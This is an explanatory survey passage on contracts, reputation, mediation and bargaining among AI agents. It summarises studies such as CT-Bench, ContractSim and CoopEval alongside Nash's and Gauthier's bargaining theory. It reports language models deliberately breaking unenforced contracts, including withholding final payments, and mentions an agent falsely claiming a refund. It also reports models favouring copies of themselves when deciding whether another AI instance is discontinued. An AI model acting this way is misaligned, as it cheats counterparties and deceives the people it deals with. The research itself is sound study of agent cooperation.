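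In the paper's set-up, one agent proposes a contract that specifies a transfer for every situation and combination of actions, and can include a payment for signing. All the other agents must accept, or everyone plays the original game. Under the contract, the agents can still act as they like, but the software adjusts their rewards automatically. The paper's example is Rose and Bill's game with 3 subtracted from every payoff, and it uses the same transfer of 1.5.

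A more demanding test is Cleanup, a video game in which agents earn reward by eating apples. The apples grow only if some agent removes waste from a nearby river, and cleaning earns no reward. A selfish agent would reject a contract that only obliged it to clean, because it would be worse off. It may agree to clean in return for a share of the reward, which the agent that eats the apples can provide.

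Side payments can therefore turn a change that would leave some agents worse off into a Pareto improvement. In another test, an ambulance is stuck behind slower cars at a lane merge. Each step of delay carries a penalty of 100 for the ambulance and only 1 for a car. The cars lose by making way, so the ambulance has to compensate them.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that with a wide enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximizes the agents' total payoff. The proof assumes that every agent can see the full state of the game and that the contract can depend on everyone's actions. The agent proposing the contract chooses the plan with the highest total payoff and sets a penalty for departing from it as large as the most an agent could gain in the whole game. The proposer then sets the signing payments so that the others do no better than they would without a contract.

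In the cap game, Rose would propose that both cooperate and that Bill pay her 1 for signing. Bill gets 1 whether he accepts or refuses, and Rose gets 3, the same as if she had cheated him. If he refused, she could persuade him by lowering the fee slightly. The result is efficient, but the proposer takes the whole gain, as in the ultimatum game that Press and Dyson compared to extortion. Christoffersen and colleagues think this often doesn't matter, for example when a fleet of robots must coordinate, but they call it clearly unfair in other settings. Letting several agents propose doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem can then fail. They suggest limiting the size of transfers, though this may lower the total payoff.

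In the experiments, groups of two, four or eight agents learned to play each of five games. The researchers designed the contracts by hand, and the agents chose only a single number, such as the fee for each piece of waste removed. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the highest possible total reward at every group size, while agents trained selfishly or with gifting did far worse.

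Ordinary training was less successful in Cleanup with four or eight agents. An agent can't judge a contract until it knows how everyone will behave under it, and early in training the agents don't yet behave sensibly. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore used randomly chosen contracts for most of the training, so that agents could learn what each was worth. The agents then learned which contracts to propose and accept. In the three more complex games, this method almost always did at least as well as a single controller that chose everyone's actions. The exception was a two-player version of a harvesting game, in which the agents had so much space that they hardly faced a dilemma.

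These agents could not break a contract, because the transfers were part of the reward they were learning to maximise. They also did not have to write or interpret one.

### Contracts between language models

Language models can write the terms of their own contracts. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested this with CT-Bench, a board game for two players, Red and Blue. The players cross a grid of 16 squares, and each step uses up a chip of the square's colour. Red has 14 red chips and 2 green ones, and Blue has 14 blue and 2 green. A player who reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for every chip left, but gets nothing otherwise.

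On 20 of the 80 boards, each player can finish alone. On another 20, each needs exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red can finish alone but Blue needs Red's help.

In the main version, players promise to supply chips for some of each other's later steps, because they can't swap chips on the spot. They can break these promises, and a player that no longer needs help has a reason to, since each chip it keeps is worth 5 points. Without contracts, the models broke an average of 32% of their promises, with rates ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

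Wyse and colleagues let the players negotiate one of three kinds of contract before the first move:

- A *coded tile contract* lists who will pay for which squares. Software makes the payments automatically, and a player who has promised a chip but can't supply it gets a score of zero.
- A *natural-language tile contract* covers the same matters but consists of the negotiation itself. Another language model rereads the conversation at every turn and decides whether it covers the proposed step.
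- A *coded points contract* is a side payment. Players promise each other up to 20 of the points they will earn for finishing, and software transfers the points at the end.

Wyse and colleagues had six models each play against a copy of itself. They measured cooperation by *normalised joint reward*, the two players' total reward as a share of the highest possible total. This averaged 0.77 without a contract and 0.89 with coded tile contracts. Points contracts (0.78) and natural-language contracts (0.75) made little difference.

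The gain from coded tile contracts was uneven:

| Model | No contract | Coded tile contract |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| **Llama Maverick** | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| **Llama Scout** | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| **Qwen-3-235B** | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| **Qwen-3-30B** | 0.52 | 0.82 |

Nearly all of the gain from contracts came from the three models that did worst without one. The other three either had little to gain or failed to gain it.

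Contracts also helped less when players could swap chips immediately. Coded tile contracts then raised the average only from 0.81 to 0.84. This would be expected if contracts mainly protect a player who has to perform first and wait for the other to reciprocate.

A smaller test that paired different models shows this protection more directly. When Qwen-3-30B moved first against GPT-4.1 on boards where each needed the other, it kept 6 of its 102 promises. GPT-4.1 scored about 3 points per game without a contract and 48.5 with a coded tile contract.

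### Why the wording made such a difference

On boards where each player needed the other, both players finished in 61% of games played without a contract. The figure rose to 79% with coded tile contracts but fell to 46% with natural-language ones. The same models negotiated both kinds of contract, and both kinds covered about 2.6 squares per game. Since the two players needed four chips from each other in total, they usually had to make further deals during the game.

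The models made fewer of these deals under natural-language contracts, proposing 1.4 per game and accepting 0.7, compared with 3.0 and 1.4 under coded contracts. When a model declined to make a deal, its written reasoning cited the existing contract 94% of the time under natural-language contracts and 74% under coded ones. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models relied too heavily on an agreement that wasn't enough to get them to the goal.

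Misinterpretation by the model that read the contracts seems a less likely cause. Wyse and colleagues found only three errors among the 1,155 steps it approved, each time because it confused a square with a nearby one. But that check didn't measure how often the model refused a step that the contract did cover, so misinterpretation may still have contributed.

The kind of contract also affected who gained. On boards where only Blue needed help, coded tile contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% and left Red's about the same. Red had the stronger position but often accepted an equal exchange of squares. Points contracts made that position easier to exploit. On 39% of these boards, the contract promised points to only one player. In one game, GPT-4.1 playing Red first demanded all 20 of Blue's points for its help, then settled for 18, offering nothing else in return.

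Red got a better deal when it knew how much Blue needed it. In another test with GPT-4.1, Red secured a net 12.9 points when the players could see each other's positions and chips, and 5.1 when they couldn't. Red also always spoke first, and it got about 60% of the promised points even on boards that favoured neither player. This is a weaker form of the advantage that a sole proposer has in Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem.

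Wyse and colleagues ran each board only once per model and contract type, except with GPT-4.1, which played each board five times and produced the same ranking of contracts. All six models date from 2025. The researchers told the models to be selfish and gave them each player's best route, so the study can't show how often agents would cheat under ordinary instructions or whether they could find good deals unaided.

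### When nobody enforces the contract

CT-Bench enforces every contract, but many real agreements depend on the parties keeping their word. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* removes enforcement and uses three much newer models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. In its main test, ContractSim, a customer and a caterer negotiate prices, deliveries and payments in plain English. They then carry out the contract over 11 weeks, alternating six payments with five deliveries. Neither can renegotiate, and no court will make them pay or deliver.

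The caterer also faces risks that the customer can't see. Ingredient prices change, suppliers send less than the caterer ordered, and stock spoils. The researchers varied these risks across six versions of the game.

The models agreed on a contract in 159 of 162 negotiations. With little or no uncertainty, the contracts benefited both sides on average in all nine pairings of models. In the two versions with the most uncertainty, they did so in only three pairings in one and seven in the other. Overall, about 15% of contracts left at least one side worse off than it would have been without a deal.

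A simple program did better than the models. It opened with a high demand and lowered it as the deadline approached, without revealing any private information. The models added clauses for bad luck only when prompted. These clauses made the contracts only slightly easier to fulfil, so the models probably chose the clauses badly.

To test performance separately, the researchers wrote 180 contracts and had the models carry them out with partners that followed fixed rules:

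- A *complier* does the best it can for itself within the terms of the contract.
- An *exploiter* does whatever pays best against a complier. In this game, that means never paying or never delivering.
- A *conditional complier* keeps the contract until the other side breaks it, and then stops paying or delivering.

The conditional complier resembles Gauthier's constrained maximiser, but it has to wait for a breach because it can't see its partner's disposition.

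When paired with conditional compliers, the models broke the contract without provocation in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 90% of games as the customer, typically by withholding the last payment after receiving all the food. It kept to the contract in 83% of its turns, about the rate expected of a customer that makes five of six payments. Defection of this kind is an old problem in games with a known last round. A conditional complier can punish a missed payment only by refusing later deliveries, so it cannot punish a customer for withholding the last payment.

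When playing the caterer, the models broke the contract in 16% to 42% of games. In one case, Claude Opus 5 made its deliveries until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, then stopped to limit its losses.

Agents that broke the contract usually did better than a conditional complier in the same position. As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 366, compared with 344 for the complier. As caterers, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each made a profit of about 54, compared with 49. Gemini 3.6 Flash also broke the contract as the caterer, but made only 41.

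Some breaches are unavoidable, since even a conditional complier running the catering business failed to deliver in 2.8% of games. But difficulty doesn't explain the models' record, because they broke contracts about as often when they had a 95% chance of being able to fulfil them as when they had a 55% chance. A preliminary analysis of their written reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the caterers' breaches as deliberate.

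In about 90% of games or more, the models stopped performing after an exploiter broke the contract. Some were slow to stop, and Claude Opus 5 lost about 20 on average as the caterer before it did.

The prompts told the models to maximise their own payoff and didn't tell them to keep the contract. A customer that withholds the last payment has therefore done what it was asked, much like the shopping agent that claims a false refund. The results provide little evidence of how the models behave when their instructions mention honesty.

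The researchers also tried adding a sentence to the prompt, which in one version told the models to avoid breaking the contract unilaterally. Another version said that the game was repeated and that they might lose future contracts with the same partner if they broke this one. With these additions, unprovoked breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games. Advice to plan ahead had no significant effect, which is further evidence that the models had been breaking contracts deliberately rather than by mistake.

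When the prompt contained both warnings, customers earned about as much as a conditional complier, and caterers earned substantially less. The person an agent works for may therefore prefer to leave the warnings out. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* concludes that an economy of AI agents would need real institutions to make contracts reliable, since both the agents and their users could profit from a breach. The sentence about future contracts only described such an institution, and the game gave the partner no chance to refuse a later deal.

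### How accurate must the enforcer be?

An institution that enforces contracts has to find out what happened and decide what the contract says about it. Both tasks leave room for error. Suppose the third party in Rose and Bill's contract misreads each player's move with probability *e*, and orders a payment of *t* whenever it thinks that exactly one of them defected. By defecting, Rose raises the chance that it takes her for a defector from *e* to 1 − *e*. Her average payment therefore rises by *t*(1 − 2*e*), and since she gains 1 by keeping her cap, cooperation is dominant only if

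*t*(1 − 2*e*) > 1.

A payment of 1.5 gives agents enough incentive to cooperate only if the third party misreads at most one move in six. If it misreads one in four, the payment has to be more than 2. The larger payment restores the incentive but makes the contract risky for honest players, because at that error rate, one of them would have to compensate the other in three out of eight meetings even though neither broke the contract. If the third party is wrong half the time, no payment is large enough.

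Interpreting contracts in CT-Bench was easy by this standard, because the model doing it could see the whole board and only had to decide whether a conversation covered a particular square. In ContractSim, a customer who receives too little food can't tell whether the caterer cheated or the basil spoiled. The contract could require compensation for every missing dish, whatever the cause, but then an honest caterer would have to pay for bad luck and would presumably charge more to cover the risk.

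Finally, the payment has to matter to the agent. Christoffersen and colleagues could subtract it from the reward that trained their agents. A language model that negotiates for a company has usually finished training, and any compensation comes out of the company's account. That compensation can deter the model only if the model considers the company's losses when it acts. The prompts in ContractSim instructed the models to do this, so a customer that would owe more in compensation than it saved by withholding the last payment would have had a good reason to pay.

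## Do language-model agents cooperate when the theory says they can?

Repetition, reputation and side payments can each make cooperation the best choice for a selfish player, but in theory none of them guarantees it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same six language models under each of these arrangements and a fourth, called mediation, and measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved.

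### Four games and six models

One of the four games is Rose and Bill's, with the same payoffs. In a *public goods game*, three players each keep one unit or put it into a pool, which grows by half before all three share it equally. A contributor therefore gets back only half of what it puts in. In the *traveller's dilemma*, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If they name the same number, each gets it. Otherwise, both get the lower number, but the player who named it gains 2 more and the other loses 2. A player who names 4 against a 5 gets 6, so selfish players undercut each other down to 2. In the *trust game*, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds.

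Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They ran every possible match-up three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. In the prompt, they told each model to maximise its own total points and called the moves "A0" and "A1".

In the repeated games, the models received a record of the last three rounds and the probability of another round, which was 80%. That is well above the threshold of 1/2 for Rose and Bill's game. In the reputation games, partners changed every round. One version showed a model what its new partner had done in recent matches. The other also showed what the partner's earlier partners had done in their own matches, and so on.

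For contracts and mediation, the models had to design the terms themselves. Each proposed a contract or a mediator, all of them voted, and the winning proposal went forward. A contract set a payment for each move and took effect only if everyone signed. For example, Rose and Bill could agree that anyone who cooperates collects 1.5 from the other. The payments cancel out when both cooperate, and the contract produces the same payoff table as their earlier side payment.

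### How a mediator works

A *mediator* is a trusted third party that moves on behalf of any player who asks it to, following a plan that it announces in advance. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. With Rose's payoff first, the game becomes:

| | Bill delegates | Bill cooperates | Bill defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rose delegates** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
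| **Rose cooperates** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Rose defects** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Bill does, Rose gets at least as much by delegating as by making either move herself. If he delegates too, she gets 2 instead of 1 or 0. Mutual delegation is therefore an equilibrium. Mutual defection is still one too, because a player who delegates alone gains nothing.

The mediator does the same job as FairBot, but the players don't have to read each other's code, and no money changes hands. The mediator's plan for when only one player delegates is essential. If it cooperated in that case too, delegating would be the same as cooperating, and Bill would get 3 by defecting.

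Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediation, contracts, repetition and the fuller version of reputation can all support any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. When there are further rounds, δ must be high enough. For the simpler version of reputation, and whenever players see only a limited number of past rounds, the proof covers only ordinary Nash equilibria, which may depend on threats that a player would rather not carry out.

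### How much cooperation each arrangement produced

The table scales the models' average payoffs so that 0 is what they would get if everyone defected and 1 is what they would get if everyone cooperated.

| | Rose and Bill's game | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| **Reputation, fuller record** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
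| **Reputation, simpler record** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

In Rose and Bill's game, each act of cooperation adds 1 to the total, so the score equals the share of cooperative moves. A high trust score shows only that models invested, because once the first player invests, the total is the same whether or not the second player shares.

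Without any mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. GPT-4o cooperated in about half of its decisions, except in the public goods game, where it mostly kept its unit.

Repetition worked nearly as well as contracts in Rose and Bill's game but much less well in the public goods game. A player in a group of three can punish a free-rider only by holding back its own contribution, which also hurts the third player. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen also often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, which tit-for-tat never does.

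Contracts worked better than mediation largely because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate, even when delegating was in their interest. Once a good contract was in force, the right move was easier to see, and only one model had to write a good one for the whole group. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as good as keeping the unit, whatever the others did.

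The gains were not always shared fairly. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 units, less than the 1 it would have kept if everyone had defected, though its results varied greatly between runs. Software enforced every contract, so no model could break one as the customers in ContractSim did. These losses came from the terms and from the moves the models chose under them.

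### What happens when users switch models

An average over every match-up includes weak models that users might soon abandon. To simulate this, Tewolde and colleagues used *replicator dynamics*, a standard model of evolution in which strategies that earn more become more common. They started with equal shares of the six models and updated the shares 1,000 times. At each step,

new share ∝ old share × e^(0.1 × average payoff),

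where the average payoff is what a model earns against the current mix. The shares are then rescaled so that they add up to 1.

Suppose half of a population always cooperates in Rose and Bill's game and half always defects. Cooperators earn 1 on average and defectors earn 2, so after one step the defectors' share rises from 50% to about 52.5%. Defectors always earn exactly 1 more than cooperators, and after 50 steps they make up more than 99% of the population. If the game is repeated at δ = 0.8 and the cooperators play tit-for-tat, they earn more than the defectors from the start, and the same update rule eliminates the defectors.

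With no mechanism, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition it rose to 0.99, and with either mediation or contracts it rose to 1.00 after rounding. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen earned the second-most in the original mix of models but the second-least in the final mix, because the models it had profited from had become less common.

The scores in this simulation rose because models that spoiled cooperation lost users, not because any model learned. The 0.99 therefore measures how well a selected group of models can cooperate. It doesn't predict what will happen when a new model arrives, particularly one built to exploit the others. The simulation also takes its payoffs from only three runs of each match-up. Still, competition favoured cooperative agents under these three arrangements, contrary to the common worry that it will drive them out.

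Tewolde and colleagues could not run the same simulation for reputation, because a player's record depends on everyone it has met, not on a single match-up.

### Why reputation did so badly

In theory, the fuller record should help, because Sugden's rule of good standing requires it. But the models did at least slightly worse with it in all four games, and much worse in the trust game. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra information, or the way the prompt presented it, hurt more than it helped. They note that people also tend to judge reputations by simple rules.

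The models also responded to δ, the chance of another round, in the wrong direction. In Rose and Bill's game with the simpler record, their average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.41 to 1.32 as δ rose from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9, even though a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. Under repetition, δ made little difference, which is less surprising because all three values are above the threshold.

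Surprisingly, models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in their last match than with partners who had no record. One possible reason is that players lacked a record only in the first round, before any model had met a defector, whereas models in later rounds probably had met one. But the models' written reasoning suggests that they weren't trying to reward good behaviour. They occasionally gave reciprocity as a reason in the repeated games but never in the reputation games, where 58% of explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other players. Models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had just defected.

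The same models did well with strangers in a stag hunt, where cooperation is already an equilibrium. The payoff for mutual cooperation was 5, and they averaged 4.96 with the simpler record and 4.89 with the fuller one, compared with 3.67 without any mechanism. Contracts raised the average only to 4.33. A mechanism that fails in a social dilemma can therefore be the best one for a problem of trust, and a designer who misjudges which game the agents are playing may choose the wrong mechanism.

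A plain label seems easier for models to use than a record. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had each model play a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner. The model first read that a questionnaire had shown the partner to be cooperative or competitive, or that nothing was known about the partner. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated about 59% of the time with partners who had a good reputation and 33% with those who had a bad one. Newer reasoning models relied on both reputation and the partner's moves. But these partners stayed for all 20 rounds, so the models could correct a first impression, which is impossible when partners change every round.

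Long records can also weaken cooperation between fixed partners. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) had copies of small open models play one another for 200 rounds and told them that the chance of another round was always 99%. It compared seven model families at three stages of training: the original model, the same model after training on example answers, and the model after further training on preferences or rewards. Letting the models see 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point at the first stage, 8 at the second and 11 at the third.

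One of their games is a three-player version of Rose and Bill's, in which the benefit to the other two is between 1.1 and 2.4 times what a player gives up to cooperate. Grim could sustain cooperation in all of these versions, because even the hardest needs a δ of only about 0.91. Yet with 40 rounds visible, models at the last stage cooperated only about 10% of the time. The original models cooperated about 54% of the time, but that figure hardly changed with the size of the benefit, so they may have been choosing almost at random between the two options. The drop therefore doesn't show that training destroyed a cooperative character.

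### Did reasoning make models selfish?

Early language models often looked cooperative. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against opponents that defected at random, at different rates. The models tended not to defect first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do and readily forgave opponents that defected less than 30% of the time, while Llama 3 exploited any opponent that didn't always cooperate. More recently, *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) found that several open models cooperated more than 80% of the time even when their partner changed every round, compared with an average of 28.5% for people in similar experiments.

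This friendliness did not always come with strategic skill. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did well in repeated games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and badly in those that require coordination. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the models' trouble acting on their predictions of the other player's move. Akata and colleagues tried to fix this by asking the model to predict that move before choosing its own.

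Reasoning models then seemed to reverse the early pattern. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models with and without built-in reasoning, playing each game 100 times. These are the numbers of times they cooperated in a single prisoner's dilemma:

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1)** | 95 | 16 |
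| **Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking)** | 96 | 3 |
| **DeepSeek (V3, R1)** | 3 | 0 |
| **Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet)** | 100 | 96 |

In a one-round public goods game for four players, GPT-4o contributed 96 times and o1 only 20. GPT-4o's contributions fell by about 60% when it was asked to work through five or six steps before deciding.

Defection is dominant in a single round, so o1's choices there were rational for a selfish player. The results of the ten-round games, in which the players knew only that "future interactions are uncertain", are more worrying. Four copies of GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, while four copies of o1 earned 740. When the two models shared a group, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by contributing less, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less too.

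Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave models a way to stop free-riders. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and each copy had 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute. In every round, a copy could join a group whose members could reward or punish one another, or a group whose members could not. A punishment cost one token and took three from its target.

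Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in the experiment the study was based on. GPT-4o contributed 13.7 and o1-mini 5.4. About 69% of o1-mini's contributions were five tokens or fewer, while the four models without built-in reasoning always contributed more than five.

However, o3-mini cooperated more when it reasoned more. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Its average payoff fell from 43.7 to 41.5 to 37.0, possibly because punishment destroys tokens.

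The Claude and DeepSeek results also suggest that reasoning isn't the whole explanation, because Claude still cooperated when using reasoning and DeepSeek defected without it. In CoopEval, Gemini and Qwen defected in single-round games even though neither was a reasoning model. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models, and that this has narrowed the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models.

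### What the prompt asks for

CoopEval, like ContractSim, instructed models to put their own payoff first. That is a reasonable way to test whether selfish agents can cooperate, but the results don't show what the models would do without the instruction. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their models no goal, so their results are better evidence of the models' own tendencies. Because the two kinds of experiment test different things, their results can differ without either being wrong.

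Small changes in wording can also alter the results. Adding a sentence about honouring agreements sharply reduced breaches in ContractSim. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), pairs of GPT-4o models prompted with cooperative personalities still cooperated fully in the last round of repeated games, but pairs that included a selfish personality generally cooperated less than in single-round games.

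Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar their partner's decisions were to their own. In a single prisoner's dilemma, all except GPT-4o defected essentially every time if the prompt didn't mention similarity. Six switched to full cooperation between 60% and 80% similarity, often reasoning that a similar partner would probably make the same choice. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Some models cooperated less when the prompt described the same information as a difference. Three cooperated after learning only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, which is hard to explain as a calculation.

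Testing models on famous games raises a further problem, because the models have read about them. Tewolde and colleagues removed the names of the games and moves, but Gemini still wrote that it was facing a "classic Prisoner's Dilemma". The models did best overall in the Prisoner's Dilemma, perhaps because it is simple or common in their training data. Mediation is a better test of reasoning in this respect, because nobody had tried it with language models before. The stronger models used it well.

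### A capacity to reason or a disposition to cooperate?

A model may cooperate because it has worked out that cooperation pays, or because it tends to cooperate anyway. Most of the arrangements in CoopEval can't separate the two, since a good reasoner and a kind one would often make the same moves:

| Situation | A selfish player that reasons well | A player disposed to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation is dominant** | Cooperates | Cooperates |
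| **Single round, or known last round** | Defects | Cooperates |
| **Likely further rounds with a reciprocator** | Cooperates | Cooperates |

The first situation is useful for checking that a model understands the payoffs. De Melo and colleagues included such a game, called the *harmony game*. The newer reasoning models almost always cooperated in it, but the older models didn't, so the older models' defections in other games may have come partly from confusion.

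Only the second situation separates the two explanations. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games, including prisoner's dilemmas that the players knew would last ten rounds. The sample prompt gives the rules and the history but no goal. The models were about equally good at coordination and strategic reasoning, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

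Part of that range may come from differences in opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 played only fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while GPT-5 Nano also played other language models, many of which defected. But the models differed just as much in how often they cooperated after a partner had cooperated, which was 93% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2% for GPT-5 Nano.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round one, stayed above 54% through round nine, and never cooperated in round ten. Cooperating until the last round and then defecting is the best reply to tit-for-tat, so Gemini appears able to reason strategically but little disposed to cooperate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that Claude values cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not apply backward induction. If it treated round ten like any other round,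 it would keep returning its partner's cooperation without considering whether that was right.

A designer can't assume that either trait will persist when a model is upgraded. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8% to 57% over several versions.

*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) separates the two explanations differently, by varying whether cooperation could benefit the model later. In its tests, the more recent models GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 made choices that could affect whether another AI instance was discontinued. Making those choices public generally had little effect on Fable, which suggests that it wasn't cooperating to protect its reputation. Fable was more willing to let the other instance be discontinued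 if that instance had been wasting resources on video games. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 behaved similarly to each other but differently from Fable. In a setting with repeated evaluations and explicit instructions, however, Fable too valued credits for copies of itself more than credits for others.

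## Whose interests count, and on what terms?

By the folk theorem, Rose and Bill can share the gains from cooperation in many ways if they are likely enough to meet again. In one equilibrium, they swap caps every day and each get a payoff of 2. In another, Rose averages 7/3 and Bill 4/3. The encyclopedia entry *Artificial Morality* treats each such equilibrium as a feasible moral norm, so the harder task for ethics is choosing among them.

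Agents that already want to act morally can face the same problem. In *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, Istrate (2021) studied players who choose the action that would be best if everyone chose it. In one game, two actions are equally good by this standard. If the players pick different ones, both get the worst possible result.

### How to split ten units

Economists treat the choice as a bargaining problem. The parties can share a gain if they agree on a division, and otherwise each gets its *disagreement point*. John Nash's solution is the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their disagreement points. Suppose Rose and Bill have 10 units to divide and get nothing if they can't agree. If Rose takes *x*, the product is *x*(10 − *x*), which is highest when each takes 5.

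Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions. It leaves no Pareto improvement, and it gives parties in identical positions the same payoff. The outcome also stays the same if one party's payoff is measured in different units, or if options the parties would not have chosen are removed. In the cap game, where the disagreement point is 1 each, the product of the parties' gains is 1 × 1 = 1 under mutual cooperation and 4/3 × 1/3 = 4/9 under the lopsided pattern, so the rule selects mutual cooperation.

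Now suppose Rose could secure 6 of the 10 units on her own. The product becomes (*x* − 6)(10 − *x*), which is highest when she takes 8 and Bill takes 2. Together they get 4 more units by agreeing than they would separately, and they split those 4 equally.

The formula's result doesn't depend on how Rose got her advantage. If she has no fallback but can make Bill lose 6 if he refuses her terms, the product is *x*(16 − *x*), and she again gets 8 and he gets 2. Rawls objected that bargaining without moral limits on the starting point may give "to each according to his threat advantage".

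### Gauthier's bargain

Gauthier's constrained maximisers keep their side of fair bargains, so his theory needs a test of fairness. Gauthier (1979), in *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality*, starts from the best result each party could get while leaving the others no worse off than without an agreement. A party's concession is then

(best result − actual result)/(best result − disagreement point).

The parties should choose the agreement that makes the largest concession as small as possible, a rule Gauthier later called *minimax relative concession*. With no fallbacks, Rose and Bill each concede half of the ten units. If Rose can secure 6 alone, she can get between 6 and 10, and Bill between 0 and 4. Each again concedes half of their range, so Rose gets 8 and Bill gets 2, as under Nash's rule.

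The two rules can give different results. For example, suppose neither Rose nor Bill has a fallback, but Bill can use only 5 units. Nash's rule still gives them 5 each. By Gauthier's measure, Rose concedes half in that split and Bill concedes nothing. Gauthier's rule makes the largest concession as small as possible, so each concedes a third, which gives Rose 6⅔ and Bill 3⅓.

Gauthier argues that rational bargainers would accept his rule. They can't agree unless somebody concedes at least the minimax amount. Whatever policy is rational for one bargainer is rational for all, so each must be willing to concede that much, and nobody has a reason to concede more. This argument relies on treating the bargainers as alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* reports a continuing dispute over whether such symmetry follows from rationality or is a further assumption. Nash's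 rule can also be defended as the rational one, and it would give Bill 1⅔ units more than Gauthier's would.

In 2013 Gauthier stopped describing the problem as a bargain between maximisers. He asked instead which outcome maximises the smallest share of their own potential gain that anyone receives. In this example, both approaches give the same division.

Neither version deals with threats. Gauthier showed how serious this is with a story about two islands. The Purple People live in a prosperous and just society. The Green People have squandered their resources, are close to collapse and cannot cross the sea. The Purples could wipe them out and take their land with no risk of significant retaliation. If the disagreement point is what would actually happen without an agreement, the Purples have nothing to gain from one and a strong reason to attack.

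Gauthier thought the attack would be wrong even if the Purples felt nothing for the Greens, but admitted that his principle could not explain why. He needed a further rule, modelled on Locke, that nobody may improve their position by worsening someone else's. In *Morals by Agreement*, this *proviso* sets the starting point for bargaining. Rose's threat to make Bill lose 6 no longer counts, and the split returns to 5 each. If she can secure 6 on her own without harming anyone, she still gets 8.

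Gauthier's contractarian case for the proviso is that people won't reliably keep agreements forced on them. Rose therefore has a reason to bargain fairly with Bill if she needs him to keep his word, but the Purples have no reason to spare the Greens, since the Purples need nothing from them. The proviso also leaves differences in talent untouched, and these alone can produce very unequal bargains.

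### Binmore's answer

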